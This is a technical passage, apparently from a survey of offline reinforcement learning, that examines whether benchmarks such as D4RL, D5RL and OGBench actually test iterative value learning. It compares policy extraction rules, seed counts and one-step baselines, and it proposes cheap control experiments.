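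The table gives scores averaged over all combinations and eight seeds. The "SARSA" and "contrastive" rows use the behaviour policy's values, so they are one-step methods.

| Task | Value function | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| AntMaze large, any goal | contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| AntMaze large, fixed goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
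| AntMaze large, fixed goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |

In the first pair of rows, IQL's values score 14 points higher than contrastive values with AWR, but the two score the same with DDPG+BC. Anyone testing only AWR would have attributed the 14-point gap to iterative value learning. On the cheetah, changing the extraction rule changes the score by up to 53 points, while changing the value function changes it by at most 30. One-step values score higher there with all three extraction rules. The maze with a fixed goal is the exception, since one-step values score zero there with every extraction rule.

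DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, and Park and colleagues conclude that policy extraction often matters more than the value-learning objective. A policy extracted from a good value function can therefore score no better than one extracted from a poor value function. Weak extraction probably affected IQL's published results on Adroit and Kitchen because they used a low $\beta$, so a tie with cloning on those tasks is little evidence of how good IQL's learned values were.

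### Limits of better extraction

Even a policy that uses its value function well in logged states must also act in states missing from the data. Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, continued training it in the simulator, and measured how far its actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, online training brought the actions closer to the expert's only in states the policy itself visited. The distance hardly changed in logged states, including ones held out from training, so the policy had apparently learned about as much as it could there offline. Two value functions of different quality could then earn similar scores, because both policies fail in the same unfamiliar states. Adjusting each action at test time in the direction that raises its Q-value, without retraining, improved scores on many tasks.

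Lin, Shan and colleagues (*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) go further and train no policy on the values. They train a policy to imitate the data, freeze it, and use the Q-function only to choose among the actions it proposes. On 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, this raised the average success rate with IQL's values from 47.9% to 68.5%. Used the same way, values from ordinary Q-learning, without the usual safeguards against actions missing from the data, also beat standard IQL in most environments, presumably because the frozen policy rarely proposes such actions.

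It is still unclear which extraction rule to prefer. Park and colleagues advise against AWR in all cases, while Kang and colleagues found that AWR-style methods transferred best between benchmarks. Part of the disagreement comes from tuning, since Park and colleagues tuned the extraction strength for each task, and DDPG+BC needs a well-chosen $\eta$ because it can choose actions outside the data. The best rule also depends on the dataset. On HalfCheetah's exploratory data, the best actions may lie beyond what a behavior-cloned policy would propose, so following the value function's gradient works better than choosing among sampled actions. Narrow expert data are the opposite case. Using IQL's values and the same nominal strength for both rules, Choi and colleagues found that AWR kept a high return on the Hopper and HalfCheetah expert data, while a policy trained like DDPG+BC failed. They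 warn that the same nominal strength may not keep both policies equally close to the data.

No extraction rule can rescue values that rank the actions wrongly, as BCQ's did on robomimic's human data.

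## What a tie shows, and benchmarks that separate the methods

On much of D4RL and robomimic, a method that clones the data or improves on it once does as well as methods that learn values iteratively. The usual conclusion is that these tasks do not test iterative value learning. Written out, the argument is:

1. On a given task, a simple method and an iterative method score the same.
2. The comparison was fair.
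3. If the task needed iteration, the simple method would have scored lower.
4. So the task does not need iteration, and its scores cannot show how well a method iterates.

### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1 depends on how noisy the scores are. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, as it often does on AntMaze, and a paper runs four seeds of each method, the standard error of the difference is $10\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$, or about 7 points. The 95% interval is then about 17 points either way, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 15. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 30 seeds per method. A tie on Hopper's expert data, where scores barely vary, is much stronger evidence of equal performance than a tie on a large maze.

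Treating both methods alike is not enough to satisfy premise 2. If both use their value functions to train the same small policy network, a good value function and a mediocre one can earn the same score. This happened on several tasks in the experiments on network size and policy extraction.

Premise 3 does not hold when the iterative methods also fail, as they all did on relocate-cloned, or when the comparison includes only weak iterative methods, as on hopper-medium before ReBRAC and EDAC.

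Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it seems. A task that does not need iteration can still show that iteration does harm, as robomimic's human data did with BCQ. Such a task is saturated as a test of what value learning can add, but researchers can still use it to check whether a method makes a good cloned policy worse.

Even if an iterative method beats every simple method in a table, the task may not need iteration, because the table may lack a good simple method. On D4RL's large "diverse" maze, for example, plain behavior cloning fails but ACT does well.

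### The rival reading

Someone could accept the first two premises and conclude instead that iterative value learning is seldom worth using. On this reading, the benchmarks are a reasonable sample of control problems, and on most of them the extra rounds don't improve performance but do lengthen training, add settings to tune and create a risk of collapse.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the sample represents the problems people want to solve. Fu and colleagues did not choose D4RL's tasks to be representative, so a count of ties on them is weak evidence about problems in general. Robomimic is better evidence for the rival reading because its data come from people doing plausible jobs, and cloning did best there.

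The two readings could both be true, but they predict different results. If D4RL's ties come from easy tasks, iterative methods should do better on a harder suite. If iteration is rarely worthwhile, harder tasks should also produce ties, or any gap should close when someone improves the simple method.

### Conditions for a real test

A task can settle this only if it blocks the objections above, which gives three conditions.

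The task must be solvable from its dataset. The best proof is a method that solves it. If no method has solved it, a solved version of the task with fewer objects, using data from the same collector, is reasonable evidence.

A benchmark separates the methods only if strong cloning and one-step baselines fail on it. The cloning baselines must use a flexible policy network and be filtered or goal-conditioned where possible, and the one-step baselines must include both bootstrapped and Monte Carlo values.

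The methods must use the same extraction rule, networks and tuning budget, and the policy network must be large enough to represent the policy implied by the values.

There is a further complication, because methods differ in two ways at once:

| | Values of the behaviour policy | Values of an improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | SARSA | IQL, CQL, TD3+BC |
| Monte Carlo | contrastive RL, regression on logged returns | needs runs of the new policy, which a fixed log lacks |

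IQL and contrastive RL differ in both row and column, so if IQL wins, the reason may be bootstrapping, which a one-step method can also do. Only a comparison along the top row isolates the effect of iteration.

### D5RL

Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) introduced *D5RL* to replace D4RL because D4RL's scores were saturating. They argue that D4RL's locomotion data come largely from the training runs of reinforcement learning agents, and that such data rarely require a method to join parts of different runs. They say the maze data do require this, but the mazes are limited in difficulty and variety. They also object that D4RL's robots are simple invented bodies, whereas their own suite simulates three real robots.

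The data for the A1, a four-legged robot, come from the training history of controllers that tracked speeds of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second. One task requires a speed of 0.75, inside that range, and another requires 1.25, outside it. A third requires walking over bumpy, sloping ground, although all the data come from flat ground. The Franka arm works in a kitchen, using camera images. One version reuses the D4RL demonstrations. A harder version has nearly 20 hours of new human data and changes the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angles in every episode. The WidowX arm must sort a shoe and a toy into separate bins, but most of its 2,000 scripted episodes complete only part of the task.

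The table gives offline scores. The two diffusion columns use a diffusion policy, one for plain cloning and the other with IQL's values.

| Task | Cloning | Diffusion cloning | IQL | IQL, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Randomised kitchen, demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Randomised kitchen, mixed | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
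| Randomised kitchen, partial | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| a1-walk | 1.01 | – | 0.96 | – |
| a1-run | 0.68 | – | 0.93 | – |
| a1-hiking | 0.96 | – | 0.94 | – |
| WidowX sorting | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| WidowX sorting, pick-and-place data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably beat simple cloning on realistic robot tasks, and that they show neither effective dynamic programming nor robustness. This is close to the rival reading, and Rafailov and colleagues build such methods themselves. But the suite mostly fails the first condition for a test of iteration. No method scores above 0.18 on the randomised kitchen or 0.25 on sorting, and the experiments do not show how well a method could do with this data. With images as input, a method may fail because it cannot locate the kettle, even if its value estimates are good, and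 Rafailov and colleagues also suspect perception. CQL scored 0.07 or less on all ten tasks, including a1-walk, where cloning scored 1.01, which looks like a problem with CQL's settings.

Stitching is not enough to solve the kitchen task from the partial data. No logged run handles all four required objects, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that no sequence of logged states leads to the full solution. Even perfect dynamic programming over the log would therefore not find one.

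The clearest gap is on a1-run, which appears to be the 1.25 metres per second task. IQL leads cloning by 0.25, about nine times the spread between seeds. But the log mixes slow and fast runs with early exploration, and cloning ignores the rewards that distinguish them. Filtered cloning or a one-step method might close much of that gap, but the table includes neither. The 0.25 on the pick-and-place data is more suggestive, since those runs complete only parts of the task and both cloning methods score 0.08, but it has no reported spread.

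### How OGBench makes tasks hard

OGBench, the goal-reaching suite by Park and colleagues discussed under stitching, meets the conditions more deliberately. It has 85 datasets in eight kinds of environment, and each task tests a policy on five start-goal pairs. The number of goals matters. On D4RL's large "diverse" maze, which has one fixed goal, goal-conditioned IQL beat QRL, a method that learns distances between states, by 64 to 37. On OGBench's version of the same maze, with five goals, QRL won by 75 to 34.

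Park and colleagues control the data through scripts, so each dataset can isolate one difficulty:

- In the *navigate* data, a noisy expert walks a maze from one random goal to the next. This is the standard case.
- The *stitch* data contain only short walks of at most four cells. Reaching a test goal can require joining as many as eight of them.
- The *explore* data come from a robot that receives a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise. They cover the maze well and contain almost no purposeful walking.
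- The *teleport* mazes have black holes that send the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. A method that mistakes luck for skill will walk into them.

Horizons are also longer, at up to 3,000 steps for a humanoid robot in the largest maze, compared with about 400 at most in D4RL's AntMaze. In the puzzle tasks, a robot arm plays "Lights Out", where pressing a button flips its own colour and that of its neighbours, and the arm must produce a requested pattern. The data contain random button presses. A 3 by 3 board has 512 patterns, so a million steps can cover them well. A 4 by 6 board has about 16.8 million, too many to memorise, so the policy must generalise over combinations.

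Park and colleagues aim for at least one task of each type on which the best current method succeeds 20 to 30% of the time. A success rate in that range shows that the task can be solved to some degree and leaves room for improvement. But the success may not come from value learning. On antsoccer-arena-stitch, in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, goal-conditioned cloning, which learns no value function, had the best score, 24.

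They also found that a dataset can easily fail the first condition. When they removed the noise from the scripted expert in the simplest cube task, success fell from 99% to 6%, because the demonstrations no longer covered states near the expert's path.

### Separation in both directions

Park and colleagues tuned all six reference methods a similar amount and ran eight seeds of each on tasks without images. They averaged the last three evaluations instead of taking the best checkpoint. The table shows four of the methods, with contrastive RL as the one-step method. HIQL learns values much as IQL does and extracts two policies from them, one that picks a nearby subgoal and another that acts to reach it.

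| Task | Cloning | Contrastive RL | IQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puzzle-3x3-play | 2 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| cube-double-play | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| scene-play | 5 | 19 | 51 | 38 |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 24 | 83 | 34 | 91 |
| antmaze-large-stitch | 3 | 11 | 7 | 67 |
| antmaze-medium-explore | 2 | 3 | 13 | 37 |
| antmaze-teleport-navigate | 26 | 53 | 35 | 42 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 8 | 60 | 27 | 89 |

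No task in D4RL's locomotion suite shows a gap like the one in the first row, where IQL solves the 3 by 3 puzzle nearly every time and cloning and the one-step method almost never do, with spreads of about one point. On the large maze, the one-step method beats IQL by 49 points. The suite containing these two tasks is more informative than one in which every task favours iteration, because it exposes a weakness in each family of methods, with manipulation favouring IQL and locomotion favouring contrastive RL.

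Contrastive RL does best on the teleport maze. Park and colleagues attribute this to its Monte Carlo values, which average over lucky and unlucky outcomes. HIQL learns only state values, so it cannot distinguish a lucky outcome from a good action.

The stitch data are less convincing. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that fit the optimal values stitch better than one-step methods. They point to HIQL, whose score on the large maze falls only from 91 to 67, while contrastive RL's falls from 83 to 11. But IQL also fits values of an improved policy, and its score falls from 34 to 7. HIQL takes its values from a method called GCIVL, and the same kind of values score only 18 with an ordinary single policy. So about 49 of HIQL's 67 points come from its two-level extraction, which no one-step method in the comparison has. By the third condition, these results do not show that stitching needs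 iteration.

Park and colleagues listed this problem among their open questions. They asked whether the manipulation tasks need the optimal values, or whether the behaviour policy's values would be enough if a method learned them better than contrastive RL does.

### The puzzle result, two years later

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that partly answer this question. Its comparison on ten standard tasks includes a plain Monte Carlo method that fits each value to the discounted number of steps the logged run took to reach the goal. The gap column is IQL's score minus the best score in the cloning and one-step columns.

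| Task | Cloning | Flow cloning | Contrastive RL | Monte Carlo | IQL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-large-navigate | 25 | 71 | 33 | 4 | 34 | −37 |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 22 | 22 | 85 | 39 | 37 | −48 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 7 | 9 | 72 | 49 | 36 | −36 |
| humanoidmaze-large-navigate | 2 | 1 | 28 | 6 | 5 | −23 |
| antsoccer-arena-navigate | 3 | 17 | 35 | 42 | 77 | 35 |
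| cube-single-play | 7 | 18 | 63 | 98 | 95 | −3 |
| cube-double-play | 1 | 4 | 35 | 8 | 64 | 29 |
| scene-play | 4 | 23 | 26 | 25 | 61 | 35 |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 1 | 3 | 5 | 81 | 98 | 17 |
| puzzle-4x4-play | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 23 |

On the 3 by 3 puzzle, the Monte Carlo method scores 81, so the 92-point gap between contrastive RL and IQL in the original results was mostly specific to contrastive RL. A 17-point gap remains, and the Monte Carlo score has a spread of 12. These runs use an easier variant in which the policy sees only the relevant part of the goal, such as the button colours, so they are not strictly comparable with the original results, though contrastive RL gained almost nothing from the change.

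The best candidates for tasks that need iteration are now cube-double, scene, antsoccer-arena and the 4 by 4 puzzle, with gaps of 23 to 35. These gaps may still overstate what iteration contributes, because none of the columns is a one-step method with bootstrapped values (the SARSA cell in the earlier grid). On the first maze, flow cloning scores 71 and plain cloning 25. Without the flow cloning result, a reader would conclude that every method struggles there and that the important differences are between value learners.

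### Longer horizons and a thousand times more data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested whether a shortage of data explains the difficulty of four of OGBench's hardest tasks, using up to a billion steps for each, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were the giant humanoid maze, the 4 by 5 and 4 by 6 puzzles, and a cube task with eight cubes. The methods were flow cloning, IQL, contrastive RL, and SAC+BC, an actor-critic method with a cloning term. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Their scores mostly levelled off far below 100%.

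The paper checked the first condition unusually carefully. It removed goals that would require generalising outside the data, gave the policies simplified goals, and showed that the same methods solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts. It then tried networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, which helped on some tasks but not enough. Nine further studies of architectures, learning rates, ensembles and other choices found no general fix.

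The paper attributes poor scaling to the length of the tasks, because errors from bootstrapping accumulate at every step. Summing several logged rewards before each bootstrap helped considerably. The paper's own method, SHARSA, scaled best overall on these tasks, which were chosen to be especially hard for offline RL. SHARSA also shortens the policy's horizon by splitting the policy into levels. It is a one-step method that combines flow cloning with SARSA, so it estimates the values of the behaviour policy.

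Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, compared ways of learning values on three of these tasks more strictly. They kept the extraction method and the other settings fixed and tuned only the strength of the cloning term for each method and task. Their own method builds long journeys from short ones. If $V(s,g)$ is the discount raised to the number of steps from $s$ to $g$, then for any state $w$ on the way

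$$V(s,g)\;\ge\;V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

with equality when $w$ lies on a shortest path. This is the triangle inequality that Myers and colleagues build into their network, written in values instead of distances. Each update joins two shorter journeys and can double the distance covered. An episode in the giant maze can last 4,000 steps, which takes 12 doublings at best, against 4,000 backups of one step each.

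| Task, 1 billion steps | Flow cloning | IQL | TD, one step per backup | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-giant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| puzzle-4x5 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| puzzle-4x6 | 0 | 17 | 13 | 37 | 51 |

Learning values is necessary here, since cloning scores zero on every task, but it is less clear that iterating on them is. The Monte Carlo method improves the policy only once, using the behaviour policy's values, and beats IQL on all three tasks, including the two puzzles, a type of task on which IQL had seemed strong. TD with longer backups could match Transitive RL, but only after tuning the backup length separately for each task.

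Transitive RL falls between the families. Like IQL, it has an expectile setting, applied to the different ways of splitting a journey, and at 0.5 it only averages over what the data show. Park and colleagues found 0.5 good enough on the medium humanoid maze and on scene-play, while the giant maze needed a higher setting. The Monte Carlo method never goes beyond the behaviour policy's values and also scored 79 on the giant maze, so this result is not evidence that going beyond them helps. On the 4 by 5 puzzle, Transitive RL's 50-point lead over the Monte Carlo method could come from joining segments or from the higher expectile, because the Monte Carlo method uses neither.

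### Luck and unconnected states

Transitive RL assumes that actions have predictable results and that the start and goal lie on the same logged run. Chowdhury and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a teleporter leads to A or to B with equal chance, the goal is one step from A, and from B it is ten steps away. The true value of entering is

$$\tfrac12\times0.99^{2}+\tfrac12\times0.99^{11}\approx0.938$$

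Transitive RL treats the lucky jump to A as something the robot can choose, so its estimate converges to $0.99^2$, or 0.980. That value corresponds to a goal 2 steps away, while the discounted average corresponds to 6.4 steps. More data will not correct this error. States that no single run connects never receive a training target.

GTRL adds an ordinary bootstrapped target for goals drawn from the whole dataset. It averages 35.2 on five stitch datasets, against 9.8 for Transitive RL, 21.3 for IQL and 16.4 for contrastive RL. Removing the goals drawn from other runs lowered scores by up to 60.6 points on deterministic tasks. The added target is a SARSA update, so the part of GTRL that carries value between runs evaluates the behaviour policy. GTRL does some policy improvement elsewhere, because it takes the larger of two targets when both exist.

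The claim to the highest average also needs a qualification, because the comparison omits HIQL. In the original runs by Park and colleagues, HIQL averaged 42.2 on the same five stitch datasets, without the simplified goals that GTRL receives.

### Which OGBench tasks are nearly used up

OGBench also has reward-based versions of its tasks, each with one fixed goal, so ordinary offline RL methods can be tested on them. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, tested 100 of these, and Zheng and colleagues tested 50. The table combines their best scores with the best goal-reaching scores from the studies above. Scores are for the standard datasets unless the table gives a size.

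| Task | Best score, any goal | Best score, reward-based |
|---|---|---|
| cube-single-play | 98 | 99 |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 100 | 99 |
| scene-play | 84 | 97 |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 91 | 93 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 89 | 95 |
| cube-double-play | 64 | 75 |
| puzzle-4x4-play | 57 | 78 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 65 | 52 |
| humanoidmaze-large-navigate | 49 | 33 |
| puzzle-4x5-play | 97 (1 billion steps) | 20 |
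| puzzle-4x6-play | 51 (1 billion steps) | 11 (10 million steps) |
| cube-triple-play | 4 | 56 (10 million steps) |
| cube-quadruple-play | 0 | 16 (10 million steps) |

The top five rows are at or near the ceiling, two years after release. They are still useful for detecting a method that breaks, but a new method can't improve on them much. Among tasks that several methods partly solve, the next four rows have the most room for improvement. On the last two rows most methods still score about zero, so differences of a few points determine the ranking. Zheng and colleagues report an average score 1.7 times the best baseline's on their hard group, or 12 points against 7.

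Retuning can shift these scores as much as a new algorithm does. ReBRAC's published score on the reward-based 3 by 3 puzzle was 21. It rose to 90 when Chung and colleagues retuned ReBRAC's cloning strength and took its other settings from their own method. On the 4 by 4 puzzle, the same changes lowered its score from 14 to 1.

Neither paper includes behavior cloning or a one-step method among its baselines. Both compare only iterative value learners, so their tables can rank those learners but cannot show what iteration adds. It would be a pity if OGBench ended up with the same problem as D4RL because papers omit these baselines, since its reference results included both kinds from the start.

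### Controls that any suite can add

Four cheap additions would make most of the ambiguities above disappear. They need no new environments.

A one-step baseline for an actor-critic method uses the change that Goo and Niekum made to CQL's training target, and for IQL it sets the expectile to 0.5. Everything else stays the same, including the network sizes, the extraction rule and the number of settings tried, so the difference between the two runs estimates what iteration adds. A Monte Carlo version is also worth running on long tasks, where bootstrapping errors can hide the benefit of better values.

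Training on zero or random rewards shows how much of a method's score comes from staying close to the behavior in the dataset. Goal-reaching tasks have no logged reward to corrupt, but hiding the goal from the policy would serve as a similar test and expose shortcuts like the one in D4RL's smallest maze.

A filtered cloning run should use the same policy network as the value learner, or a better one, since flow cloning beat plain cloning by 46 points on one maze. Goal-reaching tasks have no return to filter by, so goal-conditioned cloning replaces filtered cloning there.

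Scores for each task, with their spread, reveal differences that an average can hide. On the giant humanoid maze, the Monte Carlo method and Transitive RL tie at 79, but the Monte Carlo method scores 83 to Transitive RL's 44 on one of the five goals, and 84 to its 99 on another. IQL scores 20 on the 4 by 5 puzzle because it always reaches one goal and never reaches the other four. A method that improved from 20 to 40 there would probably have solved one more goal, not become twice as reliable.

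The controls work best together because each detects a different shortcut. On D4RL's hopper-medium, ReBRAC scores nearly 19 points higher than the best one-step method but only 8 points higher than ATAC trained with zero rewards. On halfcheetah-random, ReBRAC leads the best one-step method by 22.6 points, and the zero-reward run scores below the one-step method. The scores come from different codebases, so these differences are rough, but by this measure halfcheetah-random is a better test of iterative value learning than hopper-medium.
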